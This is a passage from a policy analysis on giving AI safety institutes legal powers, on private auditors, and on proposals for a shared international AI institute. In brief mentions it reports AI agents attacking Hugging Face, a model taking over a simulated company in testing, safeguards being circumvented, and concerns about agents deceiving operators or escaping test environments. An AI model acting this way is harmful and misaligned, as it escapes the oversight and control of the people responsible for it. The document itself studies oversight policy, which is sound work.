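A law can also protect an institute from its own government without giving it any power over developers. Congress has not formally authorised CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so a commerce secretary could rewrite its remit in a press statement. Jay Obernolte's bill, which the House science committee approved in June, would put CAISI into law, authorise its funding until 2032 and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) also mentions a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap but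 withdrew it.

Under this bill CAISI would still have to ask companies for their models. But a commerce secretary alone could no longer abolish it, and its staff could plan tests that take more than a year to build. A Senate bill by the Republican Todd Young, which Cantwell co-sponsored, would also establish the centre in law and have it develop voluntary testing standards.

Early in 2025, British ministers were still promising a law to strengthen their AI institute, but none had followed by autumn 2026. The Ada Lovelace Institute had argued for one in 2024, complaining that no regulator could refuse approval to a dangerous model. An Act could list the AI institute's duties, so that a minister would need Parliament's consent to drop a subject such as bias. It could also make giving the institute access a condition of selling a model in Britain, so that the institute would no longer depend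 on a developer's goodwill.

The second job is harder for Britain than for the European Union, whose market is more than six times as large. A developer that disliked the condition could delay its British launch by a few months. If the White House asked an American company to withhold a model from British testers, as it reportedly did in September, a British law would force the company to displease one of the two governments.

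### The case for compulsion

Britain's trouble over Mythos 5.1 is the obvious argument for legal powers, because access that a company gives voluntarily can end without anyone breaking a rule. The argument is stronger for American powers than for British ones, because Congress can compel American developers to supply their models before release, while Parliament can do so only if those companies want British customers.

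Another argument for giving institutes legal powers is that their findings may otherwise change nothing. No public case clearly shows a developer delaying a model because of what an institute found, and in most countries an official who receives an alarming report has no specific power to act on it. Virkkunen made the same point when she said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

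The American government has also intervened without such a law. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights. A sufficiently alarmed administration will find some power to use, so Congress is partly choosing between improvised intervention and intervention under a known procedure. A statute could require evidence, set a deadline and allow an appeal, which developers might well prefer to improvised intervention.

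### The case against

Companies might share less if cooperation could lead to a fine. Developers now give institutes access that no law requires, including to model versions without safeguards, and their engineers discuss problems with the testers. A law that compels a company to hand over a model and its documents can't make an engineer call a tester and admit to being worried, and such calls will be rarer once lawyers review every message. The Commission has tried to limit this effect by allowing an informal dialogue before it requests access, and the office has a tool for whistleblowers.

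Testers could also become less candid if their reports can be used to justify fines. When UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company, it acknowledged that the company had no defenders. If the report had been the basis for a fine, that admission would have helped Anthropic contest it. Testers might therefore mention fewer weaknesses in their work, or choose tests for how well they would hold up in court. European companies have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before a fine, and can ask the Court of Justice to cancel it. These protections are proper, but they encourage officials to write reports that argue the case against a company.

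Reviews would probably slow some releases. If there are three generations of frontier models in 12 months, as Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords, a 60-day review would take up half the time between generations. A developer could start the review while still running its own tests, but the NSA might then examine a version that changed before release. A guaranteed month would allow much better testing than the four days UK AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra before publishing its results, and it does not seem excessive for a model that can break into power stations.

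The testing methods are the most serious difficulty. A law might, for example, block any model with a better than even chance of completing The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated network. UK AISI made ten attempts with each version of Mythos Preview, which would have been too few for a regulator to say with confidence whether either version was above that threshold. More attempts would reduce this uncertainty, but they would not establish whether 50% was the right threshold or how the model would perform against a company with a security team.

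This is a strong argument against rules that automatically ban a model based on its test score, but a much weaker one against compelled access, since a developer can hand over a model without anyone deciding how dangerous is too dangerous. Better access would also help the methods mature. There is therefore a strong case for powers to demand information and compel access, at least in countries with the staff to use them. A power to delay a release is reasonable if the delay is short and has a fixed end, as in Gottheimer's bill. Governments should use a power to block a model only when several kinds of evidence support doing so, and the decision should belong to someone who can weigh more than a test score.

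### One body to test and another to decide

One way to protect the testers is to let an institute examine models while a separate regulator decides what to do. American air safety works this way. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to order them. The investigators have no power to ground an aircraft, so they can say what they think went wrong without having to defend an order in court.

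The European Union and Gottheimer's bill both keep testing and enforcement closer together. The EU's AI Office evaluates models and is part of the body that imposes fines. Under the bill, the NSA would test models and make recommendations that developers would generally have to follow. Australia may separate the two jobs more clearly, since it already has an institute and now plans a regulator that could impose penalties.

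Even if an institute were separate from the regulator, developers would still know that its findings might reach the regulator. Suppose an institute finds that a model gives good advice on making nerve agents. If it tells the regulator, the developer will be as careful with the institute as it would be with the regulator. If it doesn't, the regulator may allow a dangerous release while another public body knows about the danger. German researchers suggested that their institute share only general findings with regulators, but that would be hard to defend in this case.

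A better rule would let the institute keep ordinary weaknesses confidential while the developer fixes them, but require it to tell the regulator about dangers above a published level of severity. The regulator should have to reply in writing by a fixed deadline, even if it decides to do nothing. American law requires a formal response to air safety recommendations within 90 days, though an AI regulator would need to be much faster. Somebody would still have to define the severity level using immature methods, but an error would lead to an unnecessary report rather than an unnecessary ban.

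The division also works only if the regulator has some technical staff of its own. Officials who can't understand a report will either approve whatever the testers suggest or believe the side that explains itself better, which is likely to be the developer.

### Private auditors and embedded evaluators

Some legislators would leave much of the checking to private firms. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Large developers would have to publish frameworks and reports on their models' risks and hire an "independent verification organization" to check that their framework is adequate and that they follow it. CAISI would license these organisations and receive their audits, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Its legal authority over the auditors would give it the job that the White House Accord left open.

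Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill partly because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. Congress might take years to replace a test that models had learned to cheat on, while a licensed auditor could drop it within a week.

State laws go in the same direction. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 shortly before Obernolte and Trahan published an early draft in June. IAPP's *A view from DC* compares SB 315 with similar transparency laws in California and New York. SB 315 differs mainly in requiring independent audits. A published safety framework gives outsiders a promise they can hold the company to, but an auditor with access to internal documents is far more likely to notice if the company breaks it. The June draft would have required such audits twice a year and protected the auditors from some legal liability.

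An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 crash, when they gave good ratings to risky mortgage securities while the sellers of those securities paid their fees. Licensing auditors helps only if CAISI is prepared to revoke their licences.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign auditors to them. Developers would still fund the audits but could no longer choose a friendly auditor. The proposal compares this with the auditing of public companies, whose accountants answer to an independent board under government oversight.

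Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to a government tester partly because of two Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to agencies when a law is ambiguous, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. They expect neutral technical oversight by such agencies to erode. CAISI's recent history partly supports this, but the clearinghouse would also be federal and could face the same political pressure.

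The clearinghouse proposal overstates the problem when it describes safety claims as relying "entirely" on companies and the evaluators they select, since the British and American institutes already test many of the leading models. The clearinghouse also has the same weakness as today's voluntary agreements if a developer can opt out after a harsh audit. Its assignments would be much more convincing if a law like the FRONTIER Act required every large developer to take part.

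Gottheimer objects that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is right about weapons, but most of what an auditor checks is less secret. For example, an outsider can check without knowing any weapons secrets whether a company delayed a release when its own rules required it. Cantwell's aide sensibly suggested that national security specialists test whether models help with biological and nuclear weapons, while private testers might examine whether agents deceive their operators or escape their test environments.

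Developers have also offered to let evaluators work inside their offices. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made a similar commitment, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. People who are there every day can see things that a four-day test would miss, such as whether managers ignore a warning from their own safety team. The access is similar in depth to what the Commission can demand, but the company can withdraw it at any time. Embedded evaluators may also come to think of the staff as colleagues, which would weaken their audits.

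Private and embedded evaluators can usefully supplement a public institute, but they are a poor replacement for it. They can increase the amount of testing and follow a company's routine work closely. Governments would still need their own testers to handle secret subjects and to judge the quality of the private evaluators' work.

### Prospects in Congress

The midterm elections of 3 November made some American legislation more likely to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Senator Cantwell is now well placed to lead the Commerce Committee. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. A new caucus on AI safety and innovation includes House members from both parties.

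Bills from the old Congress lapse in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A bill usually needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which would require four Republicans if every Democrat supports it. Trump's June order expressly rejected mandatory licensing, so he might veto a compulsory review. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, including at least 11 Republican senators.

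Lawmakers also disagree about whether a federal law should replace state laws. OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI and a federal law that adopts the main state requirements and then stops states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding state laws a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so it overrides only weaker state laws. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes by the end of November.

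Putting CAISI into law looks easiest, since the House science committee supported it unanimously and developers wouldn't have to do anything new. Compulsory review before release looks hardest, though another incident like the attack on Hugging Face could change that quickly. States may act before Congress does either of these things. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and the Illinois legislature has already tried to require independent audits.

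## Whether countries should build a shared international institute

A government with no testers of its own gains little from a legal right to examine models. Some people therefore want countries to build an institute together, but they have different institutions in mind. It could be a proper secretariat for the Network, or a pooled institute for middle powers (countries with economic and diplomatic weight but far less AI than the United States or China). It could also be a joint research laboratory, or an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

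Some of these ideas are older than the institutes. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described four possible bodies: an expert commission, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a large research project on safety. Several of the researchers worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose models such bodies would want to study. The paper did not claim that this was the best way to divide the work, and it left open whether countries should create new organisations or expand existing ones.

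### Four proposals

A stronger secretariat for the Network would change the least. The Network has no budget or staff of its own, so a joint test happens only if a member volunteers to organise it. A permanent staff of perhaps 20 people could schedule the tests, keep a bank of unpublished questions and store the results. The leaders behind a Finnish-Norwegian appeal of September 2026 asked countries to build on "existing international mechanisms". That would fit this idea, but they did not mention the Network or set out a plan for it.

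Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr come closer to proposing a pooled institute. According to *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), PYMNTS's summary of their commentary, they want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to pool money for safety research institutions and share testing facilities. These countries would also admit AI products to their combined markets only if developers accepted pre-release testing and independent audits. Shared facilities would need staff and somebody in charge, although the proposal is not quite for a single institute. The case for a separate European institute is weaker, because the EU AI Office already tests models on behalf of 27 countries. A European institute would mainly add testers who do not work for the regulator.

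Ho and colleagues proposed the research laboratory, modelling it on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, the international fusion project. It would have its own computers and engineers, and would study how to make advanced models more reliable and harder to misuse. They worried that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where those researchers are most useful, and suggested letting people hold posts at both. They also expected developers to resist sharing models that a visitor could copy. That problem is smaller now that a laboratory can study fairly advanced open-weight models instead.

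The inspectorate has the most political support. On 21 September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal with the leaders or foreign ministers of 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. They asked for mandatory testing before release and for evaluators with enough access to assess the risks (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). More than 30 leaders had endorsed the appeal by late October.

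The word "explore" commits the leaders to little. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that they did not specify the thresholds or create a mandatory testing regime. They also had not settled where the institution would belong. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays a Politico report, says that Stubb would personally prefer a body within the UN but did not want anyone to reject the idea for that reason alone. Støre hoped that the G7 or the G20 would take it up, because they are smaller and more focused.

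The proposers left many details open, so the entries below on funding and first steps are mostly inferences from what each body would have to do.

| | Network secretariat | Pooled institute | Research laboratory | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | No detailed plan; compatible with the September appeal | LaForge and Orr, in outline | Ho and colleagues | Støre and Stubb, in outline |
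| Members | The Network's ten | Middle powers, including EU countries | At first Britain, the United States, developers and civil society; later many more | UN members |
| Funding | Small annual contributions | Pooled national budgets | Large contributions for computers and engineers | Contributions from all members |
| Access to models | Whatever members can obtain | A condition of selling in members' markets | Agreements with developers; open-weight models | Rights under a treaty |
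| Powers | None over developers | None of its own; members could close their markets | None | Setting standards, verification, convening governments |
| First step | Agree on a budget and a host | Two or three governments commit money and staff | Settle security rules with one developer | Agree on what to verify, with the United States and China |

### Reviewing evidence and testing models

Countries already share two bodies that review evidence about AI. One produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio leads and for which UK AISI has provided the secretariat. Nearly 100 experts contributed to its first full edition, in January 2025, and 30 countries nominated advisers. The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and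 Nobel Peace Prize laureate, co-chair the panel, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*.

The UN panel had published its first thematic brief by late September 2026. António Guterres, the secretary-general, welcomed it and invited outside experts, including staff of AI developers and safety institutes, to take part in the panel's work (Elbalad News' *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*). The panel also called the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI (quoted in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*).

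Neither body's job is to test models. Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model can take over a hospital's network. An institute with access to the model can build a simulated hospital network and test the model on it. A review panel can collect published tests, notice that one team gave the model far more time than another, and explain how much confidence the results deserve. If nobody has tested the model against anything like a hospital, the panel can only report that the evidence is missing.

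Reviewers therefore depend on what institutes publish. When the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, it reduced the evidence available to the UN panel and the American public. But reviewing is easier to do internationally because it doesn't require a developer's permission or access to dangerous secrets. Experts from rival countries can read the same papers without any of their governments handing over a model.

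Ho and colleagues foresaw some of the difficulties. One precedent for their expert commission was the UN's climate panel, but they noted that its latest assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while there was still little research on the risks of advanced AI. They feared that governments would politicise the work, and suggested that the pace of AI might require smaller, less formal panels. A yearly report is slow for a field that changes so quickly.

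### What countries would gain

UK AISI costs about £66 million a year. If the 20 countries represented in the original September appeal split that equally, each would pay £3.3 million a year. The larger benefit would be in staffing. Twenty national institutes would compete for the same few specialists in AI and cyberattacks, and many would end up with two or three each, too few to build a serious test. A single institute could hire 50 of them to work together in one building.

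Countries might also negotiate better as a group. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but together they can keep some technological independence. A developer could ignore Norway alone, but would find it much harder to ignore Norway, Canada, Japan and the European Union if they all refused to let it sell its ordinary products until their shared institute had tested its most dangerous model.

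That would give Europeans some influence over models that companies offer only to American organisations, which the AI Act barely covers. But carrying out the threat would deprive companies and hospitals in the member countries of products they use every day. Developers would probably wait to see which government gave in first.

A shared institute could also help countries that are unlikely ever to have a serious one of their own. Moldova, for example, which endorsed the September appeal, currently has to rely on whatever developers and larger countries choose to publish. As a member, it could ask for tests in Romanian and read the complete results, including those that did not interest the British or American governments. It would also have some say over how much risk the institute treats as serious, which is partly a political judgment.

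### What could go wrong

International organisations are often slow, but a former chief of staff at the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, argues in the IPS Journal article that governments can move quickly in a crisis. Governments created the International Energy Agency soon after the oil shock of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering.

Both examples suggest that an international body can be set up quickly, but each began with a fairly small group of like-minded countries. Ho and colleagues accept that urgent dangers may call for such a group at first. They also note that many countries outside the Financial Action Task Force follow its standards because they find them useful. The energy agency is a less encouraging precedent because its members could promise to share oil they already held, while middle powers don't have American models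 to share.

American control over access is therefore the most serious objection to a pooled institute. Britain is a close ally with an excellent institute, yet its access was still in dispute in September. Biometric Update reports that in June an American directive on foreign users led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone for 18 days, because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. A shared institute in Helsinki would have lost both models too. Twenty governments could protest more forcefully than one, but they would still need the American government's consent, or at least a developer willing to defy it.

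Secrecy is another difficulty. If testers find a reliable way to get a model to give instructions for making a nerve agent, they can tell the developer and perhaps a close ally, but they would hesitate to tell 20 governments, some of which may not trust one another. Sharing models also creates more places from which they could be stolen. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist, has said that even now AI companies could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. Ho and colleagues suggest dividing information so that each researcher sees only what a project requires. This would help, but members who paid for the institute might object if its staff kept the most important findings from them.

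A single institute would also make some mistakes harder to notice. The Network's members found errors in their first joint test because three teams got different scores on the same mathematics problems. A shared institute should therefore leave a few national teams with enough money and access to repeat some of its tests. Keeping these teams would reduce the saving, but it would still be large for countries that have no team.

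A secretariat for the Network would avoid most of these problems, because the national institutes would still hold the secrets and run separate tests. For the same reason, it would do little to improve access. Shared facilities for testing open-weight models seem a sensible next step, since nobody can withhold those models and the results would be useful to countries with or without institutes.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

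There are good reasons to compare a shared AI institute to the IAEA. A dangerous model, like a nuclear weapon, can harm people far from the country that built it, and governments may refuse to restrain their own developers if they suspect that rivals are cheating. Training a frontier model also requires large data centres with many specialised chips, and only a few countries supply those chips. Ho and colleagues discuss inspections of large data centres as a partial counterpart to nuclear safeguards. An inspector could count the chips, look at records of their use and check whether a company had declared its largest training runs.

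The comparison becomes much less useful after that, because nuclear inspectors know roughly what they are looking for. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb. AI has no equivalent figure, and although the September appeal refers to capability thresholds, institutes still disagree about how to interpret a test result.

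Unlike uranium, an AI model can be copied, and inspectors cannot recall it once someone has published its weights. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an AI counterpart of the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread would be so hard to control.

Even inspecting data centres may reveal less over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1 million in four years. Inspectors could still find the companies working on the most advanced models, but they would have more and more trouble finding everyone who could build a less advanced model that was still dangerous.

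Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. A similar bargain for AI would exempt the United States and China, which have most of what inspectors would want to see. If they did accept inspectors, each would worry about the other learning its secrets. Ho and colleagues point out that countries struggled to agree on verification for chemical weapons and failed to agree on it for biological weapons. Biology may be the closer parallel to AI, since the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon.

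They also mention civil aviation, a model that might suit middle powers better. Countries can close their airspace to flights from places that do not meet international safety standards, and they could similarly restrict imports of AI from countries without adequate rules. This would give foreign governments some influence over developers in the US and China without sending inspectors there, though it would not reveal a secret training run in either country.

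### Burnham's compact

Andy Burnham has proposed common rules but not a shared institute. At the UN on 22 September he promised to put AI "at the heart" of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into effect, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

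By 30 November Burnham had named the agreement the "Manchester Compact" and given it four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. 10 Downing Street said that the British institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Florida in December. The Straits Times reported that Burnham hopes to sign the compact in November 2027, though he admitted that the world could not wait until then to act.

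The principle on independent experts would help institutes most, if countries interpreted it to include access before release. Burnham has not said publicly who would check that each country keeps its promises. Because the G20 includes the United States and China, the compact has a better chance of affecting the leading developers than an agreement among middle powers would, but either country could also weaken it.

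Britain did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called its absence noticeable. Britain may have wanted to avoid provoking Washington, or to keep its own institute at the centre of any new arrangement, but these are guesses. The disagreement cannot be very deep, since Britain and Norway agreed in November to explore closer cooperation between UK AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, including exchanges on testing and on the capabilities of advanced models (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*).

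King Charles has been trying to persuade AI companies to prevent misuse of the technology. On 4 December, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others attended the launch of his Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. The principles include shared responsibility for "foreseeable harms" but are not intended to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

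### Trump, Xi and the G20

Trump quickly dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported during Burnham's September visit. His administration had already persuaded every G20 country to support the Carolina Principles, which advise governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it (Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*). Ministers endorsed the principles a few weeks before Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, and leaders are due to adopt them formally at the Florida summit, where Burnham also plans to outline his ideas.

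The Carolina Principles are an obstacle to an inspectorate with powers over developers, but hardly to a shared institute that only tests models. They are also non-binding. Four G20 members, Australia, Canada, Germany and Turkey, endorsed the September appeal for an international institution soon afterwards. In November Australia also promised a new AI regulator.

Trump is more willing to deal with China directly. In September the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that month, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious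 incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The Network has never had such a channel to China. If this one works, a tester who discovers that a Chinese model is attacking foreign computers will be able to reach someone in Beijing, though only through the American government.

Bessent said after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Shenzhen, Trump also repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", but conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it".

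The dialogue gives other countries no say. Anthony Albanese has asked the United States and China to agree on a global pact similar to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty (Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*), and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Burnham needs both countries on board. Governments can discuss the issue at the UN General Assembly's planned informal meeting on 15 December, its Global Dialogue on AI Governance planned for May 2027, and the next AI summit, in Geneva that June. By then a new UN secretary-general will have replaced Guterres. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider that choice critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*. Guterres welcomed the proposal for an international institution, and his successor will have to decide how hard to press for it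 while the American president opposes global regulation.
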